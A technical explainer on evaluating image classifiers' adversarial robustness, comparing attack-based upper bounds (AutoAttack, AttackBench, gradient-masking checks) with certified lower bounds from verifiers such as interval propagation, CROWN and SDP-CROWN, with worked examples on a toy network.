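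If the classifier takes ordinary image files, in which each pixel has one of 256 levels, the next step is to round the attack's result to those levels. Rounding can erase a change found by an attack that works with real numbers. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result to the nearest valid level and, where this weakened the attack, adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again. They could make an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This is a change of 1/255 in ℓ∞, the smallest possible between two different image files, so for these images the upper bound equals the true distance.

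An evaluation should save the adversarial input after rounding, the original input and the exact version of the classifier. Anyone can then confirm the bound without the attack code, which a table of distances doesn't allow. The saved input should be the closest adversarial input found during the run. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last input they tried, so their benchmark records every query and keeps the best. The attack's settings, random seeds and number of queries are also worth saving because they show how hard someone searched for a smaller bound, though they don't affect whether the bound is valid.

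## Checking whether an attack has found the smallest change

An attack may find a much larger change than necessary, as DeepFool did on the example network. One check is to run other attacks, which may find a smaller change. Another is to compare the changes that attacks find with the proved minima on networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

### Common causes of a loose bound

Gradient descent often stops at a local minimum, a point that no small move improves even though a better point exists elsewhere. When this happens, runs from different starting points usually end at different distances from the original input. The remedy is to restart many times, with more than one attack, and keep the smallest result for each input. Using only the attack with the best average gives looser bounds, because an attack with a poor average may still find the smallest change for some inputs.

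When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny, and the computer may round it to zero. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a large constant has this effect. It weakens the attack but leaves ε* unchanged, because the decision boundary doesn't move. Lee and Chandrakasan found losses below 10⁻⁸ on many of the images where FGSM failed. They then computed the loss with the second most likely class as the target, which made the loss large again. On a 50-layer network for small photographs, this reduced accuracy under FGSM from 19.8% to 3.4%.

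Gradients can also point the wrong way. A ReLU with a negative input has zero slope, so the gradient doesn't reflect its effect even if the next step will switch it on. Lee and Chandrakasan found that 8% of the ReLUs and 21% of the max-pooling units, each of which passes on the largest of several inputs, switched during a single FGSM step of 8/255. A large gap between the margin after a step and the value predicted from the slope is the sign of this problem.

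The remedy is to compute the gradient as if each ReLU were a softplus, the smooth function log(1 + e^z), while still testing every candidate on the real network. At the origin, both ReLUs in the example network receive −0.5, and the slope of softplus at −0.5 is 0.378. The slope of the margin in x1 therefore changes from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2 × 0.378 = −0.255. An attack that follows this gradient in small steps moves right instead of left and reaches the ℓ2 minimum at (1.333, 0).

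Such corrections can nearly eliminate an apparent difference in robustness between networks. Under ordinary PGD, one of Lee and Chandrakasan's networks looked 10.1 percentage points more robust than a version one-sixteenth as wide. With both corrections, the difference was 0.4 points.

An attack may also stop before it has converged. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After five steps of PGD, its accuracy was 7.1%, compared with 0.1% for a network without the penalty, but after 100 steps its accuracy was below 0.1%. Evaluators can check for this problem if they keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops falling.

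Steps can also be too long. On the example network, an ℓ∞ attack that starts at (0.4, 0.4) and moves 0.5 at a time passes from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.4, 1.4) and returns a distance of 1.4. With steps of 0.1, it finds the true distance, 1. If halving the step size changes the result, the step was too long.

Finally, the attack software may be faulty. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should succeed on every input. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack changed the predicted class of only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images under those conditions. Running a second implementation of the same attack is an easy way to check for such a fault.

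### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make gradients useless without making the network more robust, an effect known as gradient masking. The attack's upper bound rises while the true distance stays where it was. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients:** the defence adds a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
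- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence randomises the network or its input, so the gradient differs from one call to the next.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients:** the defence evaluates a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next evaluation.

The best-known case comes from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, which accepted 13 papers on defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined the nine that claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks reduced six of these to about 0% accuracy and partially broke the seventh.

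They did it by fitting the attack to the defence. If the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. If a step had no derivative, they replaced it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan later used the same kind of replacement for ordinary ReLUs.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
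- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would show none of these signs, so each sign proves that the attack is missing some. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the second sign as strong evidence of masking. If attacks without gradients do only somewhat better, the paper suggests a mixture of masking and real robustness.

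The absence of all five signs proves much less, because some masked defences show none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack removed most of the choices that had let evaluators use a weak attack by accident. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

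1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD aimed at particular wrong classes. Its loss divides the margin by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
3. FAB aimed at particular wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradient.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by over 10 percentage points. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers.

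AutoAttack normally tests one radius, so it doesn't measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example. At the usual radii, it is also too strong to distinguish between networks without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's results depend on image resolution and that its changes are easy to detect. Detectability matters to a real attacker but doesn't affect the upper bound.

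A more serious limit is that fixed settings can't fit every defence. *Auto-ART* describes defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each input before classifying it. These defences had looked more robust than they were because the gradients through this random process were flawed and tests ran it only once per input. The review also reports masking in networks trained with TRADES, a well-established method, under certain training settings. For such cases, a standard suite is only a starting point, and evaluators have to design an attack for the particular defence.

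### AttackBench

Even a well-designed attack depends on its settings and code, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses. Cinà and colleagues measured how much with AttackBench, a benchmark that compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the attacks' original authors. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 queries per image. All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 ran on four ImageNet networks. The paper reports 815 experiments, although these counts add up to 650.

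For each image, the reference is the smallest distance that any implementation found. Let ρ be the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ the smallest radius at which the reference distances leave no image correctly classified. Let A be the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy against radius, from zero to ε₀, and A* the same area for the reference distances. The attack's optimality score is

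(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*).

The area A equals the attack's mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero and distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose the reference distances for two correctly classified images are 1 and 2, and an attack finds distances of 1.5 and 2. Then ε₀ = 2, A = 1.75 and A* = 1.5, and the score is 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

The table shows the leaders by average score over the networks. APGD_t is APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn.

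| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, ahead of APGD_t at 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD_t, 97.6% | APGD_t, 99.2% |

No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best attacks missed some smaller changes that another attack found. APGD was designed for a fixed radius, but it did well when Cinà and colleagues used a ten-step search over radii to make it estimate distance. None of the best attacks used a fixed step size.

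Differences between implementations of the same attack were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox about 26%. The Toolbox version made five random starts instead of one, and used up its queries before it could try smaller radii. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original scored only 39.1%, against 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original minimised a cross-entropy objective, while AdvLib used the loss unaffected by the scale of the scores. Cinà and colleagues also found errors that made some attacks crash.

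The reference distance is only an upper bound. If an image's true distance is 1 but the smallest perturbation any attack finds has size 2, the benchmark treats 2 as optimal. A score of 98% therefore means an attack comes close to the best known result, which may be far from the minimum.

### Comparison with proved minima

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's attack directly, using Reluplex to find the true minimum. Their network for MNIST digits had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. For ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they compared the change the attack found with the smallest change that produced that digit. They repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network, meaning one trained on the results of attacks. Each row of the table covers the cases that finished, out of 90.

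| Network | Norm | Finished | Mean attack distance | Mean proved minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to support a conclusion about ℓ1 on the ordinary network. The 38 finished ℓ∞ cases are not typical of the full set of 90. The mean attack distance over all 90 was 0.063, so Reluplex mostly finished on cases where the attack had already found a small change. We don't know how far the attack's distances were above the minimum on the cases Reluplex did not finish.

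Individual errors could be much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had led to a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true minimum fixed this, but random initial steps didn't help much. So restarts that work well on a two-input network may do little on one with 784 inputs.

The attack's errors on the same image also tended to occur together. For one image of a 9, the proved minima on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results, depending on the target class. Attacking every wrong class and keeping the nearest result therefore gives less protection against overestimating the minimum than it would if the errors were independent.

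The same experiment tested whether adversarial training increases the distance or only hinders the attack. Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 of the ℓ∞ cases. In these, the mean proved minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but growth by a factor of 4.2 is an increase of about 320%. The attack alone gave nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the proved minimum fell, by 12.8% on average.

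Later comparisons cover more images. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used about 4,500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 18 small networks with ordinary or adversarial training. They kept the smallest ℓ∞ change found by six attacks and random noise, then computed the exact minimum with MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The attacks' distances exceeded the minimum by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster set of attacks, which took eight hours on a desktop computer, did about as well. The full experiment with the verifier took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

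Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which MIPVerify didn't prove a minimum, so their sample may also favour easy cases. For the rest, the attack distance predicted the exact distance almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), and they suggest correcting the attack's result with a fitted line. The corrected distance may be a better estimate, but it is no longer an upper bound. They published the attacks' results and the exact minima as a dataset, UG100, which anyone can use to test a new attack.

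Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, found larger errors than Marro and Lombardi. They took AutoAttack's ℓ∞ bounds for 40 digits on each of three MNIST networks and used a verifier to search for smaller changes, lowering the bound by 2% at a time. The verifier lowered 53.3% of the 120 bounds, by a median of 22% and a maximum of 58%. AutoAttack's bounds may be even further above the true minimum, because the verifier stopped after 30 minutes and searched only for changes that produced the wrong class AutoAttack had last found. The networks had up to six hidden layers, whereas Marro and Lombardi's were relatively shallow, which may explain part of the difference.

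At a fixed radius, we can compare the robust accuracy measured with an attack to the exact robust accuracy. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, the exact robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4 was 52.4%. Lee and Chandrakasan got 55.0% with ordinary PGD and 54.1% with their corrections, so even the better attack missed an adversarial example for 1.7% of the images. None of these experiments used a network as large as those in AttackBench.

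### Estimates with a provable error

Brau and colleagues looked for an error bound that doesn't require a verifier. From the input, they follow the gradient in a straight line and measure the ℓ2 distance t to the first point where the prediction changes. For any constant ρ between √2 and 2, they proved that inputs close enough to a smooth boundary satisfy

t/ρ < ε*(x) ≤ t.

The proof uses the fact that a small piece of a smooth boundary is almost flat, and that the gradient near the boundary points almost along the shortest path to it. How close an input must be to the boundary depends on how sharply the boundary bends, and for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, any distance works.

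Brau and colleagues recommend ρ ≈ 1.461. On the example network, t/ρ is a valid lower bound at (0.4, 0.4), where t and the true distance to the boundary are both 0.805. It fails at the origin, where the line meets the boundary at (−2, 0), so t = 2 and t/ρ = 1.369, which is more than the true distance of 1.333. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the network has kinks and the origin is too far from the boundary.

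No practical method gives the size of the region where the theorem holds for a deep network. Brau and colleagues estimated it by comparing t with a "ground truth" distance for each test image, but that distance came from a penalty attack like Carlini and Wagner's and is itself an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the estimated region extended 0.13 from the boundary, while the mean distance found by the penalty attack was 0.49. They then ran attacks limited to changes of size t/ρ. These succeeded on one CIFAR-10 image inside the estimated region and one image from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, so t/ρ was not a lower bound for those two images.

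## Proving a lower bound by approximating the network

A lower bound on ε*(x) covers every change up to some size, so no number of tested inputs can establish it. Verifiers instead replace the network with a simpler approximation whose margin is never higher than the real margin. If the approximate margin stays positive throughout a ball of radius ε, the real one does too, and ε*(x) is at least ε. If the approximate margin falls below zero, the result is inconclusive because the real margin may still be positive. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) therefore classes most of the methods below as sound but incomplete, meaning they return either "verified" or "unknown".

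### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

The crudest description keeps one number per rival class, the Lipschitz constant L_j. This is the most that the margin g_j can change per unit of change in the input. A change of size ε lowers the margin by at most L_j·ε, so

ε*(x) ≥ the smallest value of g_j(x) / L_j over all rival classes j.

Weng and colleagues show that L_j is the largest dual norm that the gradient of g_j takes anywhere. For a linear margin, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact formula for linear classifiers.

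For a deep network, finding L_j exactly is hard. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. On the example network in ℓ∞, a change of size ε moves the input of each ReLU by at most 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the two ReLUs together move the margin by at most 4ε. The term 0.5·x1 adds at most 0.5ε, so L ≤ 4.5. Since the margin at the origin is 1, the certified distance is 1/4.5 ≈ 0.22, compared with a true distance of 1.

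The calculation assumes that both ReLUs respond as strongly as possible at once, which would require x2 to rise for one and fall for the other. The exact constant avoids this. The gradient of g takes four values, one on each piece of the plane, and their dual norms are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The largest is L = 1.5, so the certified distance is 1/1.5 = 0.67. This is still below 1 because the bound applies the steepest slope from the start, while the margin near the origin changes at a rate of only 0.5. Checking every piece isn't practical for a large network, since each extra ReLU can double the number of pieces.

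One can also bound the slope only within a ball of radius R around the input. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for smooth networks with one hidden layer. The certified distance is then the smaller of g_j(x)/L_j and R, because the slope outside the ball is unknown.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, extended the idea to deeper ReLU networks with a method called Fast-Lip. It first determines which ReLUs are always active in the ball, which are always inactive, and which are unstable, meaning their input can have either sign. Then it finds the steepest possible slope for each input coordinate separately. With both ReLUs of the example network unstable, the slope in x1 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the slope in x2 between −1 and 1. The dual norm is at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which certifies a distance of 0.4. The bound is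 loose because it combines slopes that never occur together. The slope in x1 is steepest when both ReLUs are active, and the slope in x2 is steepest when only one is.

### Passing intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds a range for every value the network computes, starting from the allowed range of each input. If a layer's input ranges have centres c and half-widths r, its linear step gives ranges with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the layer's weight matrix, b is its bias vector, and |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

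On the example network, for a radius ε of at least 0.25, the steps are:

1. Both x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε.
2. The ReLU inputs, x1 + x2 − 0.5 and x1 − x2 − 0.5, lie between −2ε − 0.5 and 2ε − 0.5.
3. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2ε − 0.5.
4. The score of class A, 1 + 0.5·x1, is at least 1 − 0.5ε.
5. The score of class B, the sum of the two ReLU outputs, is at most 4ε − 1.
6. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.5ε − (4ε − 1) = 2 − 4.5ε.

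This bound reaches zero at ε = 2/4.5 = 0.44, twice the distance given by the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound. Both bounds fall at a rate of 4.5, but the interval bound also accounts for the fact that each ReLU stays at zero until its input has risen by 0.5.

The remaining slack comes from treating each range as independent of the others. Step 4 uses x1 = −ε, while step 5 uses x1 = ε. Step 5 also uses x2 = ε for the first ReLU and x2 = −ε for the second. No single input can have all these values. In a deep network, every layer widens the ranges again, so intervals usually give a poor bound unless the network was trained to suit them.

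### From a margin bound to a certified radius

In the example, the bound on the margin is a simple formula in ε, so we can solve for the ε at which it reaches zero. In a real network, the range of every ReLU input and the set of unstable ReLUs change with ε. Verifiers therefore compute the bound for one value of ε at a time and search for the largest value at which it is positive.

Bisection does this with any of the methods here. Suppose an attack on the example network has found a change of size 1, so the search runs from 0 to 1. With intervals, the results are:

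| Radius ε | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | unknown |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | certified |
| 0.375 | 0.313 | certified |
| 0.4375 | 0.031 | certified |
| 0.469 | −0.109 | unknown |

The search converges to 0.444. Its low end is always a valid lower bound on ε*, because each success proves that the whole ball of that radius is safe. The high end is only a radius at which this method failed to prove safety. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest found for any of them.

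### Replacing each ReLU with two straight lines

Intervals lose the connection between a ReLU's output and the original input. Linear relaxation keeps some of it. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

for any slope a from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at l and u. A stable ReLU needs no approximation, because it always equals either z or zero.

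A verifier substitutes these lines into the margin, starting from the last layer. Where a ReLU's weight in the margin is positive, it uses the lower line, and where the weight is negative, the upper line. After it has done this for every layer, the margin has a lower bound that is linear in the network's input, A·x + b. The lowest value of this over a ball of radius ε is

A·x + b − ε · (dual norm of A),

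with no need for an optimisation solver. For a network with any number of layers, the procedure is:

```
MARGIN_BOUND(x, ε):
    for each layer k, from first to last:
        l_k, u_k ← range of its ReLU inputs        # same procedure, started at layer k
    A ← weights of the last ReLU layer in the margin
    b ← constant term of the margin
    for each layer k, from last to first:
        for each ReLU i in layer k:
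            if l ≥ 0:        line_i ← z
            else if u ≤ 0:   line_i ← 0
            else if A_i ≥ 0: line_i ← a_i · z
            else:            line_i ← u/(u − l) · (z − l)
        b ← b + sum of A_i · (constant of line_i)
        A_i ← A_i · (slope of line_i), for every i
        b ← b + A · b_k;  A ← A · W_k              # go back through the linear step
    return A · x + b − ε · ‖A‖_q                   # q: dual of the chosen norm
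```

On the example network, we can do the same by hand. Call the two ReLU inputs z1 and z2. Both ReLUs have negative weight in the margin, so only the upper lines matter. For ε of at least 0.5:

1. As before, z1 and z2 lie between −2ε − 0.5 and 2ε − 0.5.
2. The upper line has slope s = (2ε − 0.5)/(4ε), so ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z + 2ε + 0.5).
3. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 − 1, the two outputs add up to at most s·(2·x1 + 4ε) = 2s·x1 + 2ε − 0.5.
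4. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 2ε + (0.5 − 2s)·x1.
5. The factor 0.5 − 2s equals −0.5 + 0.25/ε, which is not positive for these radii, so the lowest value is at x1 = ε.
6. This gives a margin of at least 1.75 − 2.5ε.

The bound reaches zero at ε = 0.70. It improves on the interval bound because x2 cancels in step 3, so x2 can no longer be high for one ReLU and low for the other.

The cancellation occurs only if we bound the margin directly. If we bound the two scores separately, A is at least 1 − 0.5ε and B is at most 3ε − 0.75. The certified distance then falls to 0.5, because the separate bounds allow x1 to take different values in the two scores. Weng and colleagues recommend merging the last layer's weights into a single margin for this reason.

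Their version of linear relaxation, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the same slope, u/(u − l). They compared it with other methods on 100 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The table shows the average ℓ∞ distances for two networks with three layers.

| Method | 20 neurons per layer | 1,024 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, layer by layer | – | 0.00007 |
| Fast-Lip | 0.014 | 0.012 |
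| Fast-Lin | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Linear programming | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Exact (Reluplex) | 0.068 | too slow |
| Attack | 0.081 | 0.148 |

On the small network, the exact distance was three times Fast-Lin's bound and only slightly below the attack's distance, so most of the gap between the bound and the attack came from the bound being too low. On the larger network, the attack's distance was almost seven times Fast-Lin's bound, and nobody knows how much of that gap was due to the attack. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound was about 300 times smaller than Fast-Lin's. Linear programming, which uses a general optimisation solver, improved on Fast-Lin's bound by about a tenth but took 53 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for Fast-Lin.

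### Choosing the lower line

The slope a of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN, which sets the slope separately for each ReLU, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, that area is 0.5 with CROWN's slope of 1 and 1.5 with Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75.

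This choice makes no difference at the origin of the example network, where the calculation used only upper lines. It does at the input (2, 1.8), where the network predicts B with a margin of 1.3. The first ReLU is active throughout the relevant ball, and the second has an input of −0.3 and is unstable. Both ReLUs now have positive weight in the margin, and the bound comes to

1.3 − 0.3a − 1.5ε.

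Fast-Lin's slope certifies a distance of 0.79. CROWN sets a to 0 and certifies the exact distance, 0.87. So the same method can be exact at one input and 30% too low at another.

In ℓ∞ tests on larger networks, CROWN's bounds were 21% higher than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% higher on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. On the CIFAR-10 network, CROWN took about 17 seconds per image on one processor core, compared with 9 for Fast-Lin. For m layers of n neurons, the computation grows in proportion to m²n³, because the verifier repeats the backward substitution to find the range of every ReLU input. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, using tangents and chords as the two bounding lines.

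A small area at each ReLU doesn't necessarily give the best bound on the margin. *Fast and Complete*, in full *Fast and Complete* (2020), used gradients to tighten the bound itself, an approach now known as α-CROWN. It treats the lower slopes as adjustable parameters. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Compute a first range for every ReLU input with intervals.
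2. Choose starting slopes between 0 and 1.
3. Propagate the linear bounds through the network and compute the bound on the output.
4. Move every slope a little in the direction that tightens that bound, and return any slope that has left the range to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat from step 3.

At the input (2, 1.8) with ε = 0.8, a starting slope of 0.5 gives a bound of −0.05, which is negative and so certifies nothing. The bound's derivative with respect to the slope is −0.3, so a gradient ascent step of size 1 lowers the slope to 0.2. This raises the bound to 0.04, which is positive and completes the proof. Stopping early is always safe because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Each step requires one additional full pass of bound propagation.

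### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines can improve the bound only up to a limit. The tightest convex description of a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by both lower lines, 0 and z. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proved that a linear program using the triangle for every ReLU is at least as tight as any method that relaxes each layer separately. These methods include Fast-Lin, CROWN, and methods that solve the problem's dual, a related problem whose solutions also bound the margin.

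The same paper measured the limit by solving the full linear program, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. This hardly narrowed the gap between proofs and attacks. It left the factor of 1.5 to 5 reported earlier for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and a factor of 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. A test of robust accuracy on the whole MNIST test set led to a similar conclusion. The table shows the results for two networks with the same architecture, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

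| Evidence | Adversarially trained | Trained for provable robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by a fast relaxation | 28.7% | 81.7% |
| Certified by the full linear program | 38.4% | 82.8% |
| Certified by an exact verifier within an hour | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Not broken by PGD | 84.1% | 86.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact verifier proved robustness for another 27% of the images, which means the relaxation caused much of the gap. For the other network, the relaxation lost less than 3 percentage points.

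The barrier for the example network is 0.70, since the linear bound already uses the upper line of the triangle. At ε = 0.70, the relaxation allows an adversarial example at (0.7, 0). Both ReLU inputs there are 0.2, but the upper line permits outputs of 0.675, just enough to bring the margin to zero. The true outputs are 0.2, so the true margin is 0.95.

According to the paper, the slack has three sources: each unstable ReLU adds some, the ranges treat the ReLUs in a layer as independent although they depend on the same input, and loose ranges in early layers make later ones looser. A method can get past the barrier by improving on any of these. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) splits unstable ReLUs into an active and an inactive case, and other methods describe several ReLUs together.

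Any fast method probably has to give loose bounds on some networks. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. P = NP would mean that many problems that seem hard have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem is about the worst case, so tight bounds may still be possible on particular networks.

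### Semidefinite relaxation

The output y of a ReLU with input z satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. The last condition involves products, so semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two quantities in the network with its own variable. It puts these variables in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, a property that any matrix of actual products has. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons, the relaxation captures how their values vary together, which the triangle relaxation does not.

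The drawback of the semidefinite relaxation is the size of its matrix. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) notes that an MNIST classifier with a single layer of 200 ReLUs already needs a 986 by 986 matrix, which has about a million entries and is close to the limit of general solvers. Chiu and Zhang stored the matrix as the product of two thin ones, with at most ten columns, which greatly reduces the number of variables. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver might miss its true minimum. They therefore compute the bound from the problem's dual, where any valid set of multipliers gives a correct lower bound, even if the solver missed the minimum.

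Chiu and Zhang tested the same MNIST networks used to demonstrate the barrier, but with ℓ2 perturbations. The table shows how many of 1,000 images each method certified on the adversarially trained network.

| Method | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Time per image at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 45 | 1 | 0.012 s |
| Full linear program | 209 | 11 | 8 s |
| α,β-CROWN (splits into cases) | 672 | 248 | 24 s |
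| Low-rank semidefinite | 762 | 411 | 47 s |
| Not broken by PGD | 774 | 471 | |

At radius 1.0, only 12 images remained undecided, so both the proof and the attack must have been nearly as good as possible. At radius 1.5, 60 images remained undecided. The network had just two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the method is too slow for most larger networks.

### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought part of this tightness to large networks. It traces the poor performance of linear relaxation in ℓ2 to the separate range that bound propagation gives each ReLU input when building its lines. Using separate ranges amounts to replacing a round ball with the box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times further from the centre than the surface of the ball. The lines must also hold at those corners, so the bound can be up to √n times looser than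 necessary.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bound but recalculates its constant term for the ball, using a semidefinite relaxation that they solved by hand. Suppose the ReLU inputs z fill a ball of radius ρ around ẑ, and the ReLUs enter the margin with weights c. For any slopes a and any positive number λ, the weighted sum of the ReLU outputs is at least a·z + h, where

h = −½ · [λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂² / λ],

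φ_i = min(c_i − a_i − λẑ_i, a_i + λẑ_i, 0).

Each layer needs only one new parameter, λ, which the verifier can tune by gradient steps along with the slopes. A full semidefinite relaxation would need about n² variables for the same layer.

On the example network, the two ReLU inputs fill a disc of radius √2·ε around (−0.5, −0.5), and both weights are −1. With slopes of −0.25 and λ = 0.5, both entries of φ are −0.5, and h = −0.375 − 0.5ε². Adding the rest of the margin gives

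g ≥ 1 + 0.5·x1 − 0.25·(2·x1 − 1) − 0.375 − 0.5ε² = 0.875 − 0.5ε².

This reaches zero at ε = √1.75 = 1.323, less than 1% below the true distance of 1.333. The table compares it with the other methods. In the ℓ2 column, the interval and linear bounds use the fact that each ReLU input moves by at most √2·ε, not 2ε.

| Certified distance from the origin | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, layer by layer | 0.22 | 0.40 |
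| Fast-Lip | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Intervals | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| SDP-CROWN | – | 1.32 |
| True distance | 1 | 1.33 |

Chiu, Chen and colleagues then tested 200 images on each of several larger networks. This table shows the share of images that each method certified in ℓ2. The last column is the share that PGD failed to break, which is an upper limit on the share that any method could certify.

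| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | Lipschitz, layer by layer | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 0% | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On ConvLarge, a network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN reduced the gap between attack and proof from 70 percentage points to 9, but took 73 seconds per image instead of 47. β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases, helped much less, certifying 5% of images in 289 seconds.

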